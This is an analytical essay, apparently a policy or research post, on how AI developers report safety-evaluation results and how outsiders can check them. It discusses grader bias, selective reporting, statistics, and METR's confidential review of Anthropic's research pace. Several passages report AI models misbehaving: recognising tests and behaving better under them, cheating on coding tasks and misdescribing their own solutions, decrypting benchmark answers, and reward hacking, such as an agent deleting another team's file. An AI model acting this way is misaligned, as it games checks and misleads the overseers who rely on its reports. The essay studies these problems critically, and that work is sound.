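If the grader's error rates differ between the two models, the developer can report an improvement that never happened. Suppose both models fail 2% of the time and the grader catches 90% of those failures in each. It wrongly flags 2% of the old model's safe responses but only 0.5% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model writes more cautiously. The measured failure rate falls from 3.76% to 2.29%, a reduction of 39%. That is slightly larger than the reduction the same grader measured for a model that had become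 five times safer.

Training can create this kind of bias. A developer that uses a grader to train its new model may teach the model to phrase violations in ways the grader misses, and the old model will look worse only because it never had that training. The best check is to have people re-grade a random sample of each model's responses, including those the grader passed, without knowing which model wrote them. A single agreement figure, such as the 75% that OpenAI published for GPT-5's factual-accuracy grader, doesn't show whether the grader's errors affect both models equally.

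Google's manual review covers only flagged responses, so it can catch false alarms but not missed violations. The review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". If a model's score got worse mainly because of false positives, the grader treated the two models differently, and the measured difference between them could be too large or too small.

Human reviewers can also mistake real failures for false positives. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on programming tasks. After skimming the runs that the graders had marked as cheating, peralice at first blamed grader bugs, because the model's account of its work looked honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. Stopping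 at the first reading would have removed real failures from the count.

### Changes to the test

A comparison is fair only if the developer runs both models on the same prompts with the same grader, tools and number of attempts. Copying the old model's score from an earlier report is risky, even if the test has the same name. Google warns against comparing results across its model cards. It doesn't state outright that it reruns the older model each time, but a percentage-point difference would mean little if it didn't.

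Changing the testing conditions can shift a score by much more than the difference between two models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, gives several examples. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. When outside researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

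The choice of prompts can also favour the new model. If two models each fail on 1% of all prompts and their failures are unrelated, neither is safer. But on a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model will fail close to 100% of the time and the new one about 1%. OpenAI's main content-safety tests for GPT-6 Astra have some of this bias, because OpenAI picked conversations that its existing models had handled badly. These tests can help show whether OpenAI fixed known problems. They are weaker evidence that the new model has fewer problems overall, since nobody selected prompts to expose its own weaknesses.

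### Results left out, and refusals

A developer that runs many tests can choose which ones to publish. If it ran 20 independent tests on two equally safe models, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant improvement. Readers who saw only that test would have no reason to doubt it. Google describes its safety tables as covering "some of the internal safety evaluations".

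Outsiders can't see unpublished tests, but they can check successive reports for measures that disappear. Google does well here, since its Flash model cards from May to August have the same five safety rows, including those where results got worse. A missing caveat is harder to spot. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic described one biology test as saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below the threshold on that test without repeating the warning.

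Refusals need their own row because a model can lower its violation rate just by refusing more. A model that refuses a random half of all requests will break the rules half as often without being any better at recognising harmful ones. A fall in violations is much more convincing if the developer also reports that the model refuses acceptable requests no more often than its predecessor did. Google's rate of refusing acceptable requests rose with each of the four Flash models of 2026. It rose by 0.25 points for 3.6 Flash, even though Google DeepMind had trained that model to minimise refusals of beneficial requests. Such a small rise is unlikely to explain the whole 5.45-point fall in the model's multilingual violations, but Google uses different prompts for the two measures, so readers can't work out how much of the fall it explains.

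### Models that recognise tests

AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased during the training of o3 and its newer models, and wrote that awareness of being tested had already affected the results of some safety evaluations. A model may behave well during the test and badly afterwards. This weakens comparisons between models, because the newer model is usually better at spotting tests. Google DeepMind found Gemini 3.7 Flash more aware of its situation than 3.1 Pro and able to tell when it was in a test.

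OpenAI's latest evidence suggests the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks. They compared each model's success rate in tests with its success rate on similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was about.

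Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose changed success rates substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. A model's belief about the test's purpose therefore seems to matter more than whether it knows it is being tested.

Experiments on Anthropic's models suggest that the effect can be very large. On a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). On the same task, then, the new model cheated 40% less often than the old one without the line and 87% less often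 with it.

These results don't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. The added line also hinted at the test's purpose, and that kind of information changed behaviour in OpenAI's experiments. The models were from different companies, too. peralice calls the work very tentative. The typical effect is probably smaller than the one reported, because peralice chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments.

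The same experiments suggest that a bait-filled test can overstate progress. Across peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice had the impression that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If so, part of the apparent two-thirds reduction came from Fable 5.2 recognising the bait.

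A model that recognises a test can also get a score that overstates its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Answers to such benchmarks also leak onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. A newer model that is better at finding these answers may appear to have improved at the task itself.

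A comparison can still be fair if test recognition affects both models equally, but an unequal effect can make it misleading. In an invented example, an old model fails 20% of the time in tests and 10% in real use, while a new one fails 12% in tests and 11% in real use. The developer would report a 40% reduction in failures even though real failures had risen slightly. To rule this out, readers need to know how much each model's behaviour changes in tests, and a developer doesn't provide that information by reporting only how often its models recognise tests.

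cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's latest system card has this weakness. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is strong because an increase from about a third to 43% is large enough to distort a comparison between these models.

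OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. According to *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026), the company also monitors models during training and deployment and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use is the most direct remedy because it records what a model does outside tests, but only the developer has the data.

### From test results to a safety conclusion

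Even a fair comparison may not support what the developer concludes from it. Stein-Perlman's main complaint, in a post on the reports for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4, is that the companies publish test results and declare their models safe without explaining how the results lead to that conclusion, or which results would have changed their minds.

His clearest examples concern biological weapons. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It called the first nearly saturated, and its models matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that the models fell short of its threshold for high risk, though it described them as "on the cusp". Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether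 Google thought the model was weaker than an expert, or stronger but still safe.

Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Sonnet 4 did not. To support the second claim, it repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman points out that being weaker than a possibly dangerous model doesn't make a model safe. Google's argument about Gemini 3.6 Flash is better structured because Google's tests had placed 3.1 Pro below the critical levels, so a model no more capable than 3.1 Pro would be below them too.

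Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three simulated networks in one group of hacking tests. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4's absolute performance must have been high. Anthropic still said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman is less critical of Google here because he thinks its hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, even though it disclosed no threshold.

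His post includes no response from the companies. They could argue that a detailed account of what a model can't yet do would help attackers, and for biological weapons that is a serious concern. But it doesn't excuse leaving out all the reasoning. Without describing any tasks, a company can say, for example, that it would expect a dangerous model to outperform human experts.

Google's more recent reporting provides some of what Stein-Perlman asked for. In the 3.7 Flash card, Google DeepMind explains why it placed the model below the critical level for weapons, so readers can at least dispute its reasons. But the card doesn't give the average score from the expert testing, or the average at which Google would have reached the opposite conclusion.

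## Finding the missing rate in other documents and by independent testing

A fair comparison can still leave the absolute rate unknown. Sometimes the developer has published the rate in another document, and if not, outsiders can often test the model themselves. Either way, the rate they find may be for different prompts or a different version of the model than those used for the original claim.

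### Searching the developer's other documents

A launch announcement usually gives the headline figure, while a longer technical document contains the tables. For example, OpenAI reported "roughly half as many flags" for GPT-6 Astra, and the full system card gave the exact rates. The missing rate may also be in addenda, appendices, footnotes or research papers.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is an early example. Its headline claim was that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, which on its own implies only that GPT-4's rate was at most 18%. But the report also had a bar chart of how often each model behaved incorrectly on such requests, so readers could estimate the rates by eye. It also gave exact rates for toxic text, which GPT-3.5 produced 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 0.73%. That test used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set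 of prompts, so outsiders could repeat it.

A more complicated case dates from October 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) opens by claiming that responses falling short of the desired behaviour had become 65% to 80% less common. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, and the new version was released on 3 October. OpenAI didn't give the failure rate in real conversations for either version.

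Further down, however, OpenAI reported the share of each version's responses that complied with the company's guidelines, in tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic. Subtracting each share from 100% gives the failure rates below.

| Topic | Fall in production failures | Test failure rate, August | Test failure rate, October | Relative reduction on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
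| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% | 8% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | about 80% | 50% | 3% | 94% |

On two of the three topics, failures fell much further on the test than in production. The two self-harm figures are close, but they may not measure the same thing. OpenAI attributed the production figure to both the improved model and additional safeguards, but the test compared two versions of the model.

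The first row is easy to misread. Compliance on the mental-health test rose by 65 percentage points (from 27% to 92%), and production failures fell by 65%. The match is a coincidence, but a reader who took the two figures for the same result would wrongly think they had found the missing production rates.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives more precise scores. Compliance rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance. These scores match the blog post's figures if OpenAI dropped the decimals instead of rounding, so they almost certainly come from the same tests.

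The self-harm scores in the post and the addendum don't match. In the post, compliance rose from 77% to 91%. The addendum has two self-harm tests, one on users' intent (87.4% to 93.3%) and one on requests for instructions (80.5% to 89.0%). The August model scored above 77% on both, so no average of the two could produce the post's figure, and OpenAI must have used different prompts or a different standard. Someone looking for the October model's failure rate on self-harm would therefore find 6.7%, 9% and 11%, which could all be correct because they measure different things.

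The addendum also includes results the headline didn't cover. Failures on extremism rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.5%. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, the rate at which the model made up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Neither result contradicts the claim about sensitive conversations, but someone who read only the post would not know that anything had got worse.

### Why a test rate can't replace a production rate

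OpenAI chose the conversations in its mental-health test for their high likelihood of producing bad responses, so it warns against treating the 8% from that test as ChatGPT's failure rate in October. It repeated the warning in its system card for GPT-5.1.

The published figures support the warning. If ChatGPT had failed in 73% of real mental-health conversations in August, a 65% reduction would have left it failing in about 26%, more than three times the 8% on the test. At least one production rate must therefore differ from its test rate.

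They could differ enormously. Imagine that real conversations about mental health are of two kinds. On the hard ones, the two models fail as often as they do on the test (73% and 8%). On the easier ones, the update made no difference. If h is the share of hard conversations, the overall failure rate fell by 65h percentage points. OpenAI reported a relative reduction of 65%, so

August production rate = 65h / 0.65 = 100h percentage points.

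In this simple model, the August failure rate equals the share of hard conversations, a share that nobody outside OpenAI knows. Each row of the table below fits both the published test scores and the 65% reduction.

| Share of hard conversations (invented) | Failure rate on easier ones | Production rate, August | Production rate, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27% | 1% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 3.5% |
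| 30% | 11.6% | 30% | 10.5% |

Real conversations don't divide so neatly, but a more realistic model would have more unknowns and leave the production rate even less certain.

OpenAI also estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By its estimates, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained such indicators or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Some users and messages fall into more than one group, so the percentages can't be added together.

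These figures measure exposure rather than the failure rate, but they can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on failures. Out of a million messages, about 100 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. After a 65% reduction, at most 35% of responses can still fall short, so at most 35 of those messages would get a poor response. The same reasoning gives at most 175 for suicide and 60 for emotional reliance. The true numbers could be far lower. These limits also assume OpenAI measured failures on the same messages it counted, and it may not have, since the 65% for mental health applies to "challenging conversations".

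Rare events are hard to count even with access to all the data. OpenAI says it has to tolerate false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. A detector might catch 99% of messages showing signs of psychosis and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. If one message in 10,000 shows such signs, about 91% of the detector's flags will be wrong. A failure rate calculated from the flagged messages would then mostly describe ordinary conversations and could be far too low.

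A relative reduction can be accurate despite this problem. If ChatGPT almost never fails on the ordinary messages, the false alarms shrink the August and October rates by the same factor, which cancels when one rate is divided by the other. The 65% could be roughly right even if both rates were badly wrong. That would be a good reason to publish a relative reduction without the rates, but OpenAI doesn't give it, though it does warn that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. It could also have published the rates with wide error bars.

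The third set of results comes from clinicians, who reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found undesired ones less common than with GPT-4o, by 39% on mental health, 52% on self-harm and 42% on emotional reliance. These figures should not be combined with the automated scores. If the clinicians had used the same prompts and standard as the automated mental-health test, GPT-4o's failure rate would have been about 13% (8% divided by 0.61), and the August version of GPT-5 would have failed more than five times as often as its predecessor. More likely, OpenAI built the automated test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which made the August model's score unusually poor.

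### Designing an independent test

If no document gives a usable rate, outsiders can measure one through the same apps and programming interfaces (APIs) that customers use. They won't reproduce the developer's rate, because they don't have its prompts, but they will know exactly what their own rate measures.

The tester should write down the policy and fix the prompts before seeing any responses. Otherwise it is easy to keep adding prompts until the model looks as bad, or as good, as expected. The prompts also determine which rate the test can estimate. A random sample of ordinary requests would show how often users meet failures, but it would need to be very large if failures are rare. Requests written to provoke violations produce more failures from fewer prompts but reveal little about ordinary use. Either test should also include some acceptable but borderline requests, to catch excessive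 refusals.

Next, the tester has to choose what to test. ChatGPT uses more than one model, and in 2025 OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Someone who tested one of those other models through the API could miss that protection and overestimate how often ChatGPT fails. The model's name isn't specific enough either, because the August and October versions were both called GPT-5 and one failed the mental-health test nine times as often as the other. Google DeepMind lists six channels for Gemini 3.8 Flash, including the Gemini app and the API, and users can adjust the model's effort level. A useful report therefore records the date, channel, exact version and settings.

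### Validating the grader

A test with thousands of responses usually needs an automated grader. A tester who knows the share of failures it catches (c) and the share of safe responses it wrongly flags (w) can correct for its errors. The true rate is

p = (measured rate − w) / (c − w).

For a measured rate of 6%, with c = 90% and w = 2%, the true rate is about 4.5%. The correction is very sensitive to w. The true rate would be 5.6% if w were 1%, and 3.4% if w were 3%. Estimating w to within 1 point requires people to label about 750 safe responses, which can be more work than the test itself.

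Those labelled examples must resemble the test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on its inputs. The paper describes classifiers built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and, unlike Google's model cards, reports absolute error rates. Although these classifiers read users' requests and a safety grader reads a model's responses, both can make more mistakes on unfamiliar or ambiguous material.

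One of the classifiers was Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions. It wrongly flagged only 0.3% of short, ordinary prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attack requests and 20.7% of requests that another model had disguised as part of a story. A tester who validated this classifier only on ordinary prompts and plain attacks would greatly overestimate its accuracy on the harder prompts.

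Kramár and colleagues also compared *probes*, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity and need far less compute to run. Simple probes trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones. The simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks placed inside very long prompts.

Even a published error rate can hide a weakness if it averages over different kinds of input. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments had an overall test error of 2.64%, yet it missed 42.5% of the attacks disguised as stories. The overall figure is low partly because it counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a product in which attacks are rare, but a reader who wants to know how many attacks get through needs the separate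 rates.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to count attempts at cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor could still miss some cases, the institute advised readers to treat its results as lower bounds.

On some subjects, people don't agree enough to set a firm standard for what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's mental-health responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so two careful testers could report quite different failure rates for the same responses. If testers published a sample of the responses with their grades, readers could see what they counted as a failure.

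### Calculating the uncertainty

The number of independent prompts needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Measuring a rate of 5% with a margin of 1 point takes 1,825 prompts. Halving the margin takes four times as many. A margin of 1 point is too coarse for a rate of 0.5%, and narrowing it to 0.1 points would take about 19,000 prompts.

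If the model never fails, the formula doesn't work, because it gives a margin of zero. The tester can instead calculate how high the true failure rate p could be before a run of n successes became unlikely. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. With no failures, that limit is about 0.1% after 3,000 prompts but nearly 6% after only 50.

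An outsider could use these methods to look for the multilingual regression reported in Google's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running about 1,350 new prompts in the same languages on each model would be enough to detect a rise of 5.4 points, provided that Gemini 3.7 Flash was still available. If the rise appeared again, it would be good evidence that the regression extends beyond Google's prompts, and the tester would also have an absolute rate for each model. If it didn't, Google's result could still be correct for the prompts and languages Google used.

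### An independent comparison of policy violations

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, ran a test of this general kind. He wrote ten policies on subjects such as hate speech, self-harm and misinformation, and used software to generate 25 adversarial prompts for each. He gave all 250 prompts to each of 20 commercial models. An AI grader marked each response as a pass or a fail, and he checked the grader against human judgements on a subset.

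Average pass rates ranged from 86.2% for the best model to 52.4% for the worst, or failure rates of 13.8% and 47.6%. With 250 prompts per model, the margin of error is roughly 4 points for the best model and 6 for the worst, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Models a few points apart could easily swap ranks in a second test. Results for a single policy are much less certain, because a model that passed all 25 prompts could still have a true failure rate of more than 10%.

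The wording of the policies matters as much as the number of prompts. The models passed 95.7% of the misinformation prompts on average but only 24.3% of those on privacy and impersonation. The impersonation policy prohibits content falsely attributed to real people, so a developer that permits political parody could fail some prompts by design. Another policy counts medical or legal advice without a disclaimer as a violation. The scores measure how well the models followed Contreras's rules, which may differ from the developers' own.

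Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software, and the paper presents the comparison as a demonstration of the product. That gives him an interest in finding problems, but he published the policies and the prompt-generation method, so others can challenge both. His comparison also applies one set of rules to many companies' models and reports absolute scores, which developers' own tables rarely do. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

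### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan launched a more current source of absolute rates, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan has published reward hacking scores for 20 models. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

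In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

With only 25 scenarios, the intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is still clear. In the worst case for precision, where the model either always or never cheated in each scenario, the margin of error would be about 19 points. If scenarios in the same environment also gave identical results, leaving only 11 independent observations, the margin would be about 29 points, and the whole interval would still be above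 30%.

The 62.8% cheating rate neither confirms nor refutes Google's content-safety table for the same model. Google counted responses that broke its content policies, while Gray Swan counted runs in which an agent cheated on a task. A model could cheat often and never write hateful content, or the reverse. Results can differ widely even among the tracker's own safety measures. Google's newest Gemini models trailed the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on cheating but were among the strongest against prompt injection. Outsiders therefore cannot use the cheating rate to calculate the violation rates that Google left out.

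Gray Swan's result does reveal a different omission in Google DeepMind's safety table, which doesn't cover whether Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats when it works as an agent. The table's five rows cover content, tone and refusals, although Google DeepMind describes the model as well suited to "production-ready agents". For a company planning to use the model that way, Gray Swan's figure is more relevant than anything in the table.

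Low cheating rates deserve more caution than high ones. A model's rate could be low partly because it recognizes that it is being tested, as peralice found with Claude Fable 5.2. A rate of 62.8% is much harder to explain that way. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. According to Faisal, it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

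### What public access can't reach

Outsiders can't rerun Google's safety tests or Gray Swan's because the prompts are secret. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to stop them from entering training data, but unlike Google, it publishes absolute rates. Independent results on prompts similar to Google's are useful evidence, but they can't show that Google calculated its own figures correctly. Checking that would require access to the prompts or a way to run the private test on secure hardware.

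Outsiders also cannot test models that a company has not released, including any its own staff use, or many older models. After OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, outsiders could measure the baseline behind the 65% claim only if OpenAI kept the August version available elsewhere.

Outside testers can usually test a model only together with its safeguards. If a harmful request fails, they often can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it, so they can't estimate how the model would respond if an attacker got past the filter. Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone can run them without the developer's filters.

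Real user traffic is the hardest thing for outside researchers to replace. Volunteers could donate their conversations, but they might differ from other users and would be least likely to share their most sensitive conversations. Collecting enough relevant messages would also be impractical. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a researcher would have to search about 18 million messages to find the roughly 1,800 examples needed to measure a 5% failure rate to within one percentage point.

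## Sending an outside reviewer to see the confidential evidence

A company can show a few outside reviewers what it won't publish, including records of real use and results for models it hasn't released. In a *high-access assessment*, reviewers get access to non-public data, staff or models under agreed limits on publication. The public gets their conclusions and whatever evidence the company lets them print.

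METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a good case to study because METR described its working terms in detail and Anthropic had already made a public claim on the same subject.

### How METR studied Anthropic

METR's assessment ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so it took roughly half a year of one person's time. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power Anthropic used for training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

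Companies rarely show outsiders the kind of data Anthropic showed METR. It included measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage that AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa points out that these dates put models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

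Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could analyse the scores Anthropic had recorded for them but couldn't rerun the tests.

Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, and readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

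### The estimate and its range

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have answers a grader can check. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main figures.

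| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that changing those assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

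METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the speed-up. Any speed-up calculated as a multiple of an earlier pace depends on estimating that pace correctly. For example, a hypothetical company that now gains 19 points a year has sped up 1.9 times if it used to gain 10, but only 1.4 times if it used to gain 13.6.

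METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that figure substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls measure how productive individuals feel, and a scientist who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

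### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions.

METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss publicly. The evidence it saw but couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

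The resulting report gives all its conclusions but only part of the evidence for them. Readers can see the benchmark estimates, the competing explanations and METR's doubts, but they can't recalculate the overall estimate because it also depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

This is a bigger problem because the confidential evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and they have to rely on that judgement more than METR itself considered ideal.

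Bottlenecks are the clearest example. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. That may be the assessment's most important finding for AI policy planners, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or how close a bottleneck might be.

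Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold a training method, but less obviously a good reason to withhold most of the best evidence. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic withheld too much without seeing what it removed. METR could judge, and Brinsa observes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

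### Two versions of the same claim

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report. Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's own calculation of 1.97 is consistent with the central estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

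The public claim fairly reflected Anthropic's best guess, since its estimate was below two and it suspected the true figure was even lower. But readers of the public version could not tell that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed the limit. Knowing this would affect how urgently a regulator treated the claim, and Anthropic could have disclosed it in one sentence without revealing anything about its methods.

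METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger conclusion from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name. She concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

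METR's figure of two and Anthropic's figure of two measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace before October 2025, whereas Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level. On that reading, AI makes research

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67 times faster.

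This assumes that AI contributed nothing during the earlier period. If AI had already made research 20% faster by then, its total speed-up would be a factor of about 1.9. So METR's headline is consistent with Anthropic's August statement, but the speed-up it implies is only just below the limit. News reports could easily have confused the two comparisons, but AP (2026) correctly reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

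The reviewers also used data on models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. With public models alone, he writes, a reader could still argue that one unusually good model had caused a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed, but the internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

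METR published this information sixteen weeks after the date of the models it was judging and about twelve weeks after Anthropic's public claim. A warning threshold is supposed to give people time to act, but for most of that period only Anthropic and its reviewers knew how close the figures were.

### How METR's reviews developed

METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, was more collaborative. The report dealt with sabotage, the danger that a model might act against its developer or users and contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes private evidence in the form of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. One of the documents was a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's own stress-testing team.

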